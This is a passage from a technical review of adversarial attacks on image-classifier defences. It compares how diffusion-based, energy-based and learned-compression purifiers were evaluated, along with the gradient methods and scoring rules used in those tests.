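Here x_t is the image at time t as DiffPure adds noise, x′_t is the image at time t as it removes noise, d is a distance, and w(t) is a weight. Raising this loss pushes the reconstruction away from the original path. Accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88%.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) dropped the additional loss. They wrote a new checkpointing module and used it with AutoAttack, which reduced accuracy to 48.05% after only ten steps.

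The table gives DiffPure's results in these tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are classifiers of the same design, and WRN-70-16 is the larger. "200 × 20" means 200 attack steps with 20 purifications averaged at each step.

| Test | Classifier | Gradient | Attack | Images | Accuracy, one purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 512 | 70.64% |
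| Nie and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 512 | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | Adjoint | PGD, 200 × 20 | 512 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | 20-step surrogate | PGD, 200 × 20 | 512 | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-70-16 | 20-step surrogate | PGD, 200 × 20 | 512 | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Disputed | DiffAttack | probably 64 | 46.88% |
| Kang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Disputed | DiffAttack | probably 64 | 45.31% |
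| Li and colleagues | probably WRN-70-16 | Checkpointing | PGD, 200 × 20 | 512 | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Checkpointing | AutoAttack, 10 × 128 | 256 | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Checkpointing | PGD with adaptive steps, 100 × 20 | 510 | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Checkpointing | PGD, 100 × 20 | 510 | 43.53% |

The checkpointed results are close enough to count as agreement. The choice of images alone gives a margin of error of roughly four points either way with about 500 images, and about six with 256, so small differences between rows don't show which attack is stronger. Li and colleagues' result is probably for the larger classifier, because the two results they compare it with, 71.29% and 51.13%, are both for that classifier.

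The DiffAttack figures are harder to interpret. All nine of its published accuracies against DiffPure, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test images and a margin of error of about twelve percentage points. Kang and colleagues describe a version of checkpointing, but Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues say that the attack on DiffPure still used the adjoint method. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and then purified the saved images again, accuracy was 55.49%. They suspect that some published attack results count an image as broken as soon as one random purification fails during the attack, even if the next would have succeeded.

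*DiffBreak* shows a similar effect. In a separate experiment on the larger classifier, Kassis and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps, checked one purification after each step, and stopped at the first error. Accuracy was 35.16%, but the attacker had up to 100 chances to get a random purification that failed, so this figure is not comparable with those in the table.

The choice of attack also matters. Lee and Kim found that, with the same surrogate gradient, AutoAttack left 63.60% robust accuracy and PGD left 46.84%. This is probably because AutoAttack stops improving an image once it has been misclassified in a single noisy evaluation, and the image it saves often fails to fool the classifier on the next random draw. Du and colleagues used AutoAttack's adaptive-step version of PGD but saved the image with the highest loss instead, and their result came within about two percentage points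 of ordinary PGD.

Side-by-side tests best show how much each gradient contributes, and in these tests a good approximation exposed most of the weakness. Replacing the adjoint method with the 20-step surrogate lowered accuracy by 27.5 points in Lee and Kim's experiment. Replacing the surrogate with the exact gradient lowered accuracy by another seven points in Du and colleagues' re-test, and by about four in a majority-vote test by Kassis and colleagues.

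Li and colleagues also checked whether their attack had stopped too early. Doubling the number of averaged purifications left 45.64%, and doubling the number of steps left 46.16%, both within the variation between runs. This is reasonable evidence that giving the same attack more computation would gain little, but a different attack might still do better.

An accuracy of 46% is still a large improvement on an ordinary classifier, whose accuracy is close to zero at this budget, but it is well below what adversarial training achieves. Lee and Kim list 66.01% under PGD for an adversarially trained WRN-28-10. When they put a shortened diffusion purifier in front of a robust classifier, accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had found that the combination helped, but they measured it with the adjoint method.

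DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on ImageNet was 40.93%, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a perturbation budget of 4/255. It fell to 28.13% under DiffAttack and to 24% with Du and colleagues' exact gradient, though the 24% was measured on only 100 images.

### Errors in checkpointing code

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the backward pass exactly reproduces the forward pass. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier implementations and concluded that all were faulty. An earlier test by Liu and colleagues, which used checkpointing, left DiffPure with 62.11% accuracy under attack, 14 points more than in the test by Kassis and colleagues. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient errors, but their attack also averaged over 128 purifications per step, while earlier work typically used 10 to 20.

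The first problem they listed was averaging too few purifications. For one CIFAR-10 image, they estimated the gradient 20 times at each sample size and measured the spread of the estimates. The spread fell steeply up to about 64 purifications and then levelled off. In theory, averaging 128 purifications instead of 10 cuts the random error by a factor of about 3.6. The practical benefit may be smaller, since PGD can average out some noise over many steps, and Li and colleagues gained nothing by going from 20 to 40.

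Another fault came from rounding. A widely used library for stochastic differential equations, torchsde, converts the starting time into its own number format and subtracts each step from that. Checkpointing code that keeps the time as an ordinary number accumulates slightly different rounding errors, so the backward pass runs the score network at different times from the forward pass. On one image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself at the purifier's usual 100 steps.

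Kassis and colleagues interpret this as a gradient nearly perpendicular to the true one, but the measurement does not establish that. An error as long as the true gradient could also mean that the computed gradient was close to zero, or that it had the right length but was 60 degrees off, in which case an attack could still make progress. The angle between the two gradients would have been more informative.

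A backward pass can also fail to reproduce the noise. This matters little in DiffPure, because each step only adds the noise z, so z does not appear in A_k, and the stored image already includes its effect. But some purifiers use random numbers inside the calculation that steers each step, so different noise changes the Jacobian. Kassis and colleagues therefore record the random numbers and reuse them in the backward pass. They also force the graphics software to use the same convolution routine in both passes, which removed a much smaller relative error of about 0.00007.

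The last fault affects guided purifiers. GDMP, a 2022 defence similar to DiffPure, pulls the image back towards the original input at every denoising step, using the gradient of a distance between the two. The input x therefore affects the output through every step, and not only through the noisy image at the start. The full gradient is a sum over all these routes:

∇ₓL = (gradient through the noisy starting image) + Σₖ (gradient through the guidance at step k)

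Ordinary checkpointing leaves out the sum. Also, the guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software does not keep by default.

On one image, leaving out the guidance produced an error more than 10,000 times as long as the correct gradient. An error that large means the incomplete gradient was itself about 10,000 times too long, but the sign function in PGD ignores length. The effect on accuracy was more modest. Kassis and colleagues cut GDMP's accuracy to 19.53% with one purification, compared with 24.53% for the earlier surrogate attack, which they say had no guidance gradients.

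Guidance appears to weaken the defence, presumably because pulling the image towards an attacked input restores some of the attack. Using surrogate gradients, Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy of 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance based on squared pixel error and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity. Under identity BPDA, accuracy was about 75% in all three cases, so that attack did not reveal the difference.

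### MimicDiffusion

Missing guidance gradients matter most for MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier. It generates the purified image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, to preserve the content. If the attacker's software omits the guidance gradients, no gradient from the loss reaches the input. Kassis and colleagues concluded that the original evaluation, which reported 92.67% accuracy with WRN-28-10, had not computed a meaningful gradient.

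With the missing derivatives restored, AutoAttack using 128 purifications per step reduced accuracy to 2.73%. But the test was also much stricter than before, because an image now counted as broken if any one of 128 purifications led to an error. When the majority of the 128 decided the answer, accuracy was 25.78%.

About 67 of the 90 points lost therefore do not depend on counting a single failure as a defeat. The other 23 points are the difference between the majority vote and the stricter test. Neither test matches the original, which purified each image once. Accuracy on a single purification could be higher than 25.78%, since an image that narrowly loses the vote is still classified correctly in almost half of its draws. It would have to be far higher to support the original claim, but it cannot exceed about 63% on the images in the majority test, because those that lose the vote are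 classified correctly less than half of the time.

### An exact gradient that does not help

Before diffusion models became popular, some researchers purified images with energy-based models. Such a model assigns each image an energy U, which is low for natural images, and the purifier moves towards lower energy while adding noise:

x_{k+1} = x_k − (η²/2) · ∇U(x_k) + η · z_k

The defence Du and colleagues chose repeats this step 1,500 times, but ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps on a single image. The defence's original paper reported 54.90% accuracy under identity BPDA, and no one had tested the defence with the full gradient.

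Checkpointing solves the memory problem but not another one. The Jacobian of each step is

A_k = I − (η²/2) · ∇²U(x_k)

where ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives. The original network uses leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. Stacking such functions gives an energy surface made of flat facets, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Every A_k is then the identity, and so is their product. The exact gradient through all 1,500 steps is the same as the one from identity BPDA, and just as misleading.

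Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy model with the same structure and a smooth activation function. When the defence averaged 50 purifications, accuracy was 49.80% under attack with identity BPDA, close to the result for the original model, and 6.08% under attack with the exact gradient. With one purification, accuracy was 44.14% and 7.84%, respectively.

This is strong evidence that the smooth model fails almost completely and that BPDA had hidden the failure. The original model's robustness is still uncertain, because it kept 53.50% under BPDA in the paper's re-test but was never attacked with a useful gradient. The paper sometimes compares the smooth model's 6.08% with the original's 54.90% as if both figures described one defence. An attacker could try running the original network forwards and using smooth activations only in the backward pass, or could craft images on the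 smooth model and transfer them to the original. The two models behaved so similarly under BPDA that it would be surprising if the original were robust to both attacks.

### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against diffusion purifiers. Let M_y(u) be the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label y for an image u. Each purification follows a random path from the noisy image to a purified image x₀. The expected probability of a wrong answer is

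Q(x) = ∫ (1 − M_y(x₀)) · p(path | x) d(path)

Once a path is fixed, so is the classifier's output. The input x can therefore change Q only by making some paths more likely than others. The proof then writes x₀ as a function of x and the random noise, whose distribution does not depend on x. If all the functions are smooth enough, this gives

∇Q(x) = −E[ ∇ₓM_y(x₀) ]

An attacker who averages gradients over many purifications is estimating the right-hand side. According to the theorem, the attack optimises the whole denoising process and shifts the purifier's output towards images the classifier gets wrong.

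The calculation shows that the attack gradient passes through every denoising step, whereas earlier work often treated the purifier as a fixed filter that an attack had to get past. A trained score network is imperfect, and the attacker can search for inputs on which its errors help the attack. Some papers had argued that purified images must be natural, but their argument assumed a perfect score network, which makes unnatural images extremely unlikely.

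The paper claims more than its proof supports. The attack never changes the score network's weights, although the paper describes it as doing so. The network responds differently because its inputs change, and the notation presents this as a change of weights. The paper's claim that the attack targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier depends on how the gradient is written. The classifier looks like a constant in the formula for Q, but expanding ∇ₓM_y(x₀) with the chain rule gives the classifier's gradient multiplied by the purifier's Jacobian.

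Above all, the theorem does not prove that a successful perturbation exists within the budget ε. The proof does not use ε, and the same reasoning applies to any smooth purifier, including an effective one. The averaging purifier in the two-pixel example passes back a correct gradient, yet no permitted change causes an error when the clean score is 0.25. The theorem also holds for a purifier that always returns the same picture, whose gradient is zero.

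The case against DiffPure therefore rests on the attacks themselves. For about half of the CIFAR-10 images, they found a perturbation within 8/255 that defeated a single purification.

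## Diffusion purifiers: judging a randomised defence

DiffPure draws fresh random noise every time it cleans an image, so the classifier may get the same attacked image right on one run and wrong on the next. Each image therefore has a probability of error, p. Testers can report very different accuracies for the same set of attacked images, depending on how many times they run the purifier and how they combine the answers.

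### Counting random draws

Call each run of the purifier with fresh noise a draw. Testers use four main rules.

- A one-draw test purifies each attacked image once. The chance of a correct answer is 1 − p. Some testers average the results of several draws per image, which estimates the same quantity with less noise.
- A worst-of-N test counts an image as correct only if the classifier is right on all N draws. For independent draws, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ.
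- In a majority-vote test, the system purifies the image N times, classifies each result and returns the most common label.
- In an averaged-output test, the system averages the classifier's scores over N draws and returns the class with the highest average.

Majority voting and averaging change the defence as well as the test, because a deployed system would also have to run the purifier N times for every image.

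Suppose a defence has a 10% chance of misclassifying an attacked image on each independent draw. The chance of at least one error in ten draws, which is enough to fail a worst-of-ten test, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A majority vote is wrong only if at least six of the ten draws are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.015%.

Voting helps only when p, the chance that one draw misclassifies the image, is below one half. If p is 60%, one draw is right 40% of the time, but a vote over 50 draws is right only about 10% of the time. One-draw accuracy doesn't show how failures are spread across images. A purifier that always fails on half the images and never on the rest scores 50%, and so does one that fails half the time on every image. Under worst-of-ten, which counts an image as correct only if all ten draws are right, the first purifier still scores 50% and the second scores 0.1%.

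### Resubmitting the same image

The worst-of-N rule describes an attacker who can keep trying. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this attacker's advantage the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs no further gradients and only has to resubmit the same image until the system misclassifies it. A defence with fixed noise gives the same answer for that image every time, so repetition gains nothing. Lucas and colleagues conclude that randomness makes a defence weaker against a persistent attacker, but their comparison covers only identical submissions. An attacker facing fixed noise could submit slightly different images, each of which would be another chance to succeed.

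*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives logging in as an example of a task where an attacker needs to succeed only once. The paper proves that accuracy over M submissions cannot be estimated without bias from fewer than M draws. In its attack on DiffPure, 46.3% of the images fooled the system on some draws but not others, and a one-draw test overstated accuracy over ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points. A login system might block the attacker after ten attempts, but Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters may keep no record of earlier attempts.

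A worst-of-ten figure should be compared with a baseline measured in the same way. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy was 91.0% averaged over draws and 76.6% under worst-of-ten. Worst-of-ten scoring therefore lowers accuracy by more than 14 points even without an attack. Repeated submissions also lower accuracy when the classifier is already robust. One adversarially trained classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. With DiffPure in front of it, accuracy under various attacks was 52% to 54% averaged over draws and 35% to 36% under worst-of-ten.

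### Do averaged gradients conflict?

Attackers usually deal with random noise by averaging gradients over many draws (EOT). Wang and colleagues argue that this can fail when different draws have different weaknesses. Suppose the attacker chooses a number r between −1 and 1, and the attacker's loss is 1 − (r − 1)² on half of the draws and 1 − (r + 1)² on the other half. The average loss is −r², which is highest at r = 0. If a draw fails only when its loss is above 0.5, r = 0 defeats no draws, while r = 1 or r = −1 defeats half of them. Wang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the best changes for the two groups are far enough apart relative to how sharply the losses peak.

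Their attack, DiffHammer, looks for the largest group of draws that share a weakness. At each step it does the following:

1. It purifies the current image ten times and computes the classifier's gradient at each purified image.
2. It estimates which further change would defeat the most draws, and gives each draw a weight equal to its estimated chance of failing under that change.
3. It averages the classifier's gradients using these weights.
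4. It sends the average back through one representative run of the purifier, and uses the result to update the image.

The last step, which the paper calls gradient grafting, avoids differentiating through all ten runs. Differentiating through all ten would take about ten times as long and lower DiffPure's average accuracy by only another 3.5 points. Leaving out the purifier's gradient, as identity BPDA does, raised that accuracy by 27 points.

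On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffHammer left DiffPure with 42.5% accuracy averaged over draws, compared with 52.7% for PGD with ordinary averaging. Wang and colleagues also report that each step of an ordinary attack tended to undo the progress of the previous one, as would happen if the gradients conflicted. They acknowledge that the reasons for the conflict are not fully understood.

Kassis and colleagues reply that the gradients were at fault, not the averaging. They found errors in DiffHammer's gradient code, corrected them, and ran the attacks again. The table compares the two papers' accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the larger WRN-70-16 classifier. GDMP is the purifier that pulls the image back towards the input while removing noise. The standard attack uses ordinary averaging, with PGD in the original tests and AutoAttack in the repeat.

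| Purifier | Attack | Worst of ten, Wang and colleagues | Worst of ten, Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten, Kassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Identity BPDA | 36.72% | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Standard | 31.05% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Identity BPDA | 51.95% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
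| GDMP | Standard | 36.91% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

(Kassis and colleagues quote the original results of the standard attack with the two purifiers swapped. The table follows the original paper.)

The reply is convincing on the main point. With corrected gradients, the standard attack did more damage than the original DiffHammer. Li and colleagues' strong attack on DiffPure also used ordinary averaging.

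However, the new results do not rule out conflicting gradients. Against DiffPure, corrected DiffHammer still beat the standard attack by seven percentage points under worst-of-ten. That gap is 18 of 256 images, more than sampling error alone would usually produce, although Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance. Under majority vote, the two attacks were almost level against DiffPure, and DiffHammer was nearly nine points worse against GDMP. This may be because DiffHammer concentrates on one group of draws. Defeating a small group is enough to succeed in a worst-of-ten test, but changing a majority vote requires defeating more than half of the draws.

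### What the worst-of-ten results measure

Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times after every step of the attack, rather than only at the end, and stopped at the first success. With up to 100 steps, an image could face as many as 1,000 random draws. Even if the probability of error were only 1% on each draw, at least one failure in 1,000 would be almost certain. DiffPure's 17.19% is the share of images that survived this process.

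The same process can defeat a majority vote. If p is 30%, a vote of ten is wrong only 4.7% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent votes is wrong is 99%. The majority-vote runs apparently also stopped at the first success, so 39.45% may be lower than the accuracy from one fresh vote on each finished image.

Worst-of-ten can also make a weak attack look strong. Identity BPDA left DiffPure with 32.81% robust accuracy under that rule. Under majority vote, it left 72.27%, while the standard attack left 39.45%. Majority vote is better at showing which attack makes errors likely, because an occasional unlucky draw rarely changes the result.

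On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 and eight draws. The standard attack left these accuracies:

| Classifier | Purifier | Worst of eight | Majority of eight | Majority, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 12.11% | 29.69% | 77.02% |
| DeiT-S | DiffPure | 21.09% | 32.81% | 77.34% |
| DeiT-S | GDMP | 20.70% | 32.83% | 75.00% |

### Averaging over 50 draws

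Du and colleagues run the attack to the end, save one image, and then score the defence by purifying that image again with fresh noise. They treat the defence as a fixed classifier whose scores are averaged over all possible noise draws, and approximate that average with 50 draws. For their energy-based purifier, scoring a saved image this way took 27 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation.

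More draws also made the results more stable. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy under attack was 48%, 57% and 58% with one draw, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50 draws.

On the full set of 510 CIFAR-10 images, averaging lowered DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with adaptive steps from 45.69% with one draw to 42.75% with 50. Against a weaker attack, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, averaging raised accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%. Both changes make sense if averaging works much like a vote, which classifies an image correctly when its error probability on a single draw is below one half and misclassifies it when that probability is above one half. A strong attack pushes more images above one half.

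The gap between 42.75% and the 17.19% in the worst-of-ten test therefore comes mostly from what the tests count. An image that fails on 20% of draws is usually safe after averaging, but it is almost certain to fail at least once in hundreds of draws. The 39.45% majority-vote result is a closer comparison, only about three points below 42.75%. Each test used its own images and classifier, and sampling error alone could explain a gap of that size.

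The stopping rule also affects comparisons between attacks. DiffAttack's saved images had already scored well above the published figure on one fresh draw, and Du and colleagues measured 61.57% with 50 draws.

### How much of the robustness comes from the noise?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that DiffPure-style defences mainly hide the best attack direction and do little to remove the attack. To test this, they gave the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would draw. This attacker knows more than the usual white-box attacker, but a real attacker could get the same numbers by learning the seed of the random number generator.

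One version of the purifier used DDPM, a sampling method that adds noise at the start and again at every denoising step. The other used DDIM, which adds noise only at the start. In tests where the attacker knew the starting noise, the DDIM version lost almost all its robustness, while the DDPM version kept a significant part. The DDPM version lost most of its robustness only when the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising.

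Lucas and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They ran DiffPure with the same starting noise every time, and it kept 67% accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD, compared with 88% for the randomised original. They concluded that 76% of the robustness came from the deterministic denoising. But they describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random component, so they apparently left the noise in the denoising steps random. Liu and colleagues also found substantial robustness when only the starting noise was fixed.

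The attack by Lucas and colleagues was also weak. DiffPure's accuracy is about 89% on clean images, so an attack that leaves it at 88% has hardly worked. They do not state a perturbation budget for this test, and they used the original attack code, which probably means the inaccurate adjoint gradient. When the defence switched between just three fixed noise patterns, accuracy returned to the original 88%, though a strong attack should have been able to target three known patterns at once. This experiment is therefore poor evidence that DiffPure would be robust with all its noise known.

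Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed all the noise in a DDPM purifier and let the attacker use it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 71.9% with random noise and 23.7% with fixed noise. On ImageNet under BPDA, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They call the accuracy that remains with fixed noise "bona fide" robustness and the rest a "randomness residual", which they attribute to gradient masking.

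The 48-point drop on CIFAR-10 probably exaggerates the role of the noise, because the attack on the random version did not average gradients. Averaging them reduced that version's accuracy under attack from 71.9% to 59.3%. Liu and colleagues used a longer attack, with 200 steps and 20 averaged draws, and reduced a similar DDPM purifier to 41.0%, so the true difference may be nearer 20 points. The same attack left DiffPure with 48.9%, close to the 48.05% that Kassis and colleagues found. Kassis and colleagues had cited a much higher figure that Liu and colleagues obtained with a short attack, 62.11%, as evidence of faulty gradients, but that figure is for a version of DiffPure with additional training on attacked images. The ordinary version scored 55.96% under the same short attack.

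"Gradient masking" may also be the wrong name for some of what remains. Let c(δ, ξ) be 1 if the system is right when the attacker adds the change δ and the purifier draws the noise ξ, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

E_ξ[ min_δ c(δ, ξ) ] ≤ min_δ E_ξ[ c(δ, ξ) ]

On the left, the attacker sees the noise and can choose a different change for each draw. On the right, the attacker must choose one change before the draw, as a white-box attacker normally does. In the earlier example, where half of the draws fail at r = 1 and half at r = −1, the left side is 0% and the right side is 50%. A better gradient could not close that gap. Hidden noise can therefore give real protection against a single submission, but not against repeated ones. The 23.7% figure is not a guaranteed minimum either, since a stronger attack on the fixed version might reduce it.

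### Compression and invariance

Yuezhang and Wei also found that the purifier moved attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average Euclidean distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. Purifying the same image repeatedly produced results that were far apart, which shows that most of this movement came from the random noise.

With the noise fixed, the purifier moved nearby images closer together. A cloud of slightly different versions of one image, with a radius of about 1.0, shrank to a radius of 0.24. For a small change η, the compression rate is

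‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where g is the purifier with fixed noise. A lower rate means that less of the change reaches the classifier. When Yuezhang and Wei increased the amount of noise added and removed, the DDPM purifier's average rate fell from 0.55 to 0.20, and its fixed-noise accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 35.3%. DDIM compressed less and was less robust. The same curve described both methods.

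This suggests that the purifier provides some protection of its own. But the rate is an average over random changes, and an attacker looks for the directions that the purifier compresses least. Yuezhang and Wei found that changes resembling natural variation between images mostly survive.

They also compared the directions of different attacks. Attacks on two fixed noise patterns had a correlation of only 0.08, and an attack on the average of many draws had a correlation of 0.17 with an attack on one fixed pattern. They therefore regard EOT as a transfer attack, which is optimised against an average system and then applied to one particular draw. This mismatch explains why EOT is weak on a single draw. The mismatch would be much smaller for a system that averages its own outputs.

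Older randomised defences often had too little randomness for averaging to matter. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated attacks on five of them with one gradient sample per step instead of 10 to 1,000. With more steps or smaller ones, the attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Taking many small steps already averages out some of the randomness. Averaging does matter for DiffPure. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, averaging ten gradients at each step lowered its accuracy from 69% to 56%.

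Gao and colleagues also describe a trade-off. A classifier must be robust to the defence's random changes to stay accurate, but the more robust it is, the less those changes affect an attack. In their simplest example, the inputs of two classes follow bell curves centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier returns the sign of the input, and the defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. The table shows the results of their formulas when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5.

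| System | Right on clean inputs | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier refitted to noisy inputs | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Refitted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The noise never raises the share of inputs that the system gets right under attack. It appears to help in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to define robustness, only because it lowers accuracy on clean inputs more than accuracy under attack. A vote removes this apparent benefit, and a vote over enough runs cancels the noise completely and recovers the original classifier. Diffusion purifiers don't behave exactly like this. DiffPure kept 39% accuracy under majority vote, compared with almost zero for an ordinary classifier, so its denoising must do more than add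 noise that a vote can cancel.

### Smooth changes that survive the vote

Kassis and colleagues then looked for a change that would work on almost every draw. Standard attacks often change neighbouring pixels in different directions, and random noise easily disrupts this fine pattern. A smooth change over a larger area, which they call low-frequency, is harder for noise to disrupt. A purifier that preserves natural variation should also preserve more of the smooth change, as the purifier in the two-pixel example preserved brightness.

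They adapted UnMarker, an attack designed to remove watermarks from images. It passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Ordinary filters use the same weights everywhere, but here the attacker can choose different weights for each pixel. The attacker also adds a direct change δ before filtering. If F is the whole chain, the attack minimises

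ℓ(F(x + δ), y) + c · max( LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 )

over δ and the filter weights. The loss ℓ falls as the purified image moves towards a wrong answer, and c is a weight. LPIPS uses the internal values of a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. The penalty applies only when this distance exceeds 0.05, and the attack discards any final image over the limit. Further constraints based on colour keep the filters from blurring across visible edges.

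Under majority vote, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% and 3.13% on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, even with 128 draws per vote. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.39%. On ImageNet, with eight draws, neither purifier exceeded 0.39% accuracy with any of three classifiers.

These figures are not comparable with the 39.45% for DiffPure at 8/255, because the low-frequency attack does not limit how much a pixel can change. A change with a low LPIPS score may be well outside the usual budget. Kassis and colleagues reply that an attacker cares whether people notice the change, and that Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure against an attack without a norm limit. Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 threshold from earlier studies, which found it strict enough to keep changes imperceptible.

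The reply is reasonable for real attackers, but the threshold deserves some caution. LPIPS is itself a neural network, and the attacker follows its gradient, so the search could favour changes that LPIPS underestimates. Testing these images with human viewers would settle that question better than using a threshold from other work. The attack also reduced a system with DiffPure and an adversarially trained classifier to 0.78%. It therefore exposes a weakness that standard adversarial training does not repair, and gives little basis for ranking diffusion purifiers against other defences.

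## Neural image compression as a purifier

Learned image compressors are easier to test than diffusion purifiers, which are slow and random, because a compressor processes each image in one pass and normally returns the same result every time. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried to break several such compressors on ImageNet and only partly succeeded. They concluded that compressors whose output looks realistic are harder to attack, and that obfuscated gradients are not the reason. Their results support the first claim better than the second.

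### How a compressor might remove an attack

Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, describe the usual design. An encoder network E turns the image x into a compact array of numbers, called latents. The compressor rounds them and stores the result in a code that uses fewer bits for likelier values. A decoder network D then rebuilds the picture:

g(x) = D( round( E(x) ) )

The coding step loses no information, so a purifier can skip it. Training minimises

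rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

Rate is the expected number of bits, and distortion is the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. Realism measures how closely the rebuilt images, taken as a group, resemble natural ones. Many compressors leave out this last term. A compressor trained without it may blur the leaves of a tree, while one trained with it generates plausible leaves.

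At low bit rates, the compressor keeps the patterns it needs for natural images and may drop the attacker's change, but it may also drop details that the classifier needs. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (Hurtik and Sochor, 2026) reports this trade-off for attacked face photographs compressed to 1,024 bytes. The attackers had no access to the face-matching network. JPEG 2000, an older format without neural networks, removed the attacks best, but on clean photographs it made about 38% of genuine matches fail at a strict threshold. The paper's own learned compressor was among the best at preserving identity and the worst at removing attacks.

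### Rounding and the gradient

The encoder and decoder are ordinary networks with usable gradients, but, as with JPEG, the rounding between them makes the exact gradient zero. Developers face the same problem in training and often solve it by adding random noise to the latents instead of rounding them. An attacker can use a similar substitute.

The gradient depends on how much of the compressor the substitute replaces. Suppose a compressor for the two-pixel image stores only the mean brightness, rounded to the nearest 0.1, and gives both pixels that value. If the attacker replaces only the rounding with the identity, the gradient is (1, 1), and the attacker correctly darkens both pixels. If the attacker replaces the whole compressor with the identity, the gradient is again the misleading (3, −1).

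Rounding can also help the attacker. The averaging purifier fails once both pixels darken by more than 0.075 if the compressor doesn't round, but darkening both by just over 0.05 is enough if it does, because the mean drops below 0.45 and is rounded down to 0.4.

### Earlier attacks

In *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2024) ran white-box PGD through a learned compressor and a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a differentiable substitute for the rounding. At a budget of 8/255, 20 steps reduced accuracy to 26.7% at the compressor's lowest quality setting and 10.0% at its highest. Without the compressor, the classifier got 89.6% and 62.8% of the same attacked images right, so most of the images caused errors only when they passed through the compressor first.

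*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) tested two learned compressors, ELIC and HiFiC, on ten easy ImageNet classes. Under a ten-step oblivious attack at 8/255, a ResNet-50 classifier kept 98% accuracy with ELIC and 96% with HiFiC. When the attack took the compressor into account, accuracy was 29% with ELIC and 20% with HiFiC. JPEG did about as well as HiFiC, at 21%.

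They also reported that compressing an image repeatedly made the defence much stronger. With five rounds of JPEG, accuracy under attack rose above 90%. *Keep It Real*, by the same four researchers, attributes this improvement to bad gradients in the attack. In its ImageNet test, an attack that differentiated through all 50 rounds of a JPEG defence left 67.9% accuracy, while one that differentiated through a single round left 7.1%. One round is probably a good stand-in for 50 because an image that JPEG has already compressed changes little when compressed again. Multiplying 50 approximate gradients together compounds their errors.

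### The attacks in *Keep It Real*

For the new study, Räber and colleagues put eight compressor settings in front of standard ImageNet classifiers. Two of the compressors, CRDR and MRIC, have an adjustable realism setting, so the same network can produce plainer or more realistic images. Hyperprior, ELIC and JPEG do not aim for realism, while HiFiC does. The attacks were:

- An oblivious PGD attack.
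- White-box PGD, which uses the gradients that the compressor's own code provides. For JPEG, this meant a smooth approximation.
- Identity BPDA, applied to the whole compressor.
- U-Net BPDA, with a network trained to imitate the compressor on the backward pass.
- A distortion attack, which ignores the classifier and makes g(x) as different from x as possible.
- An adaptive realism attack, which takes its gradient from the same compressor at a different realism setting.

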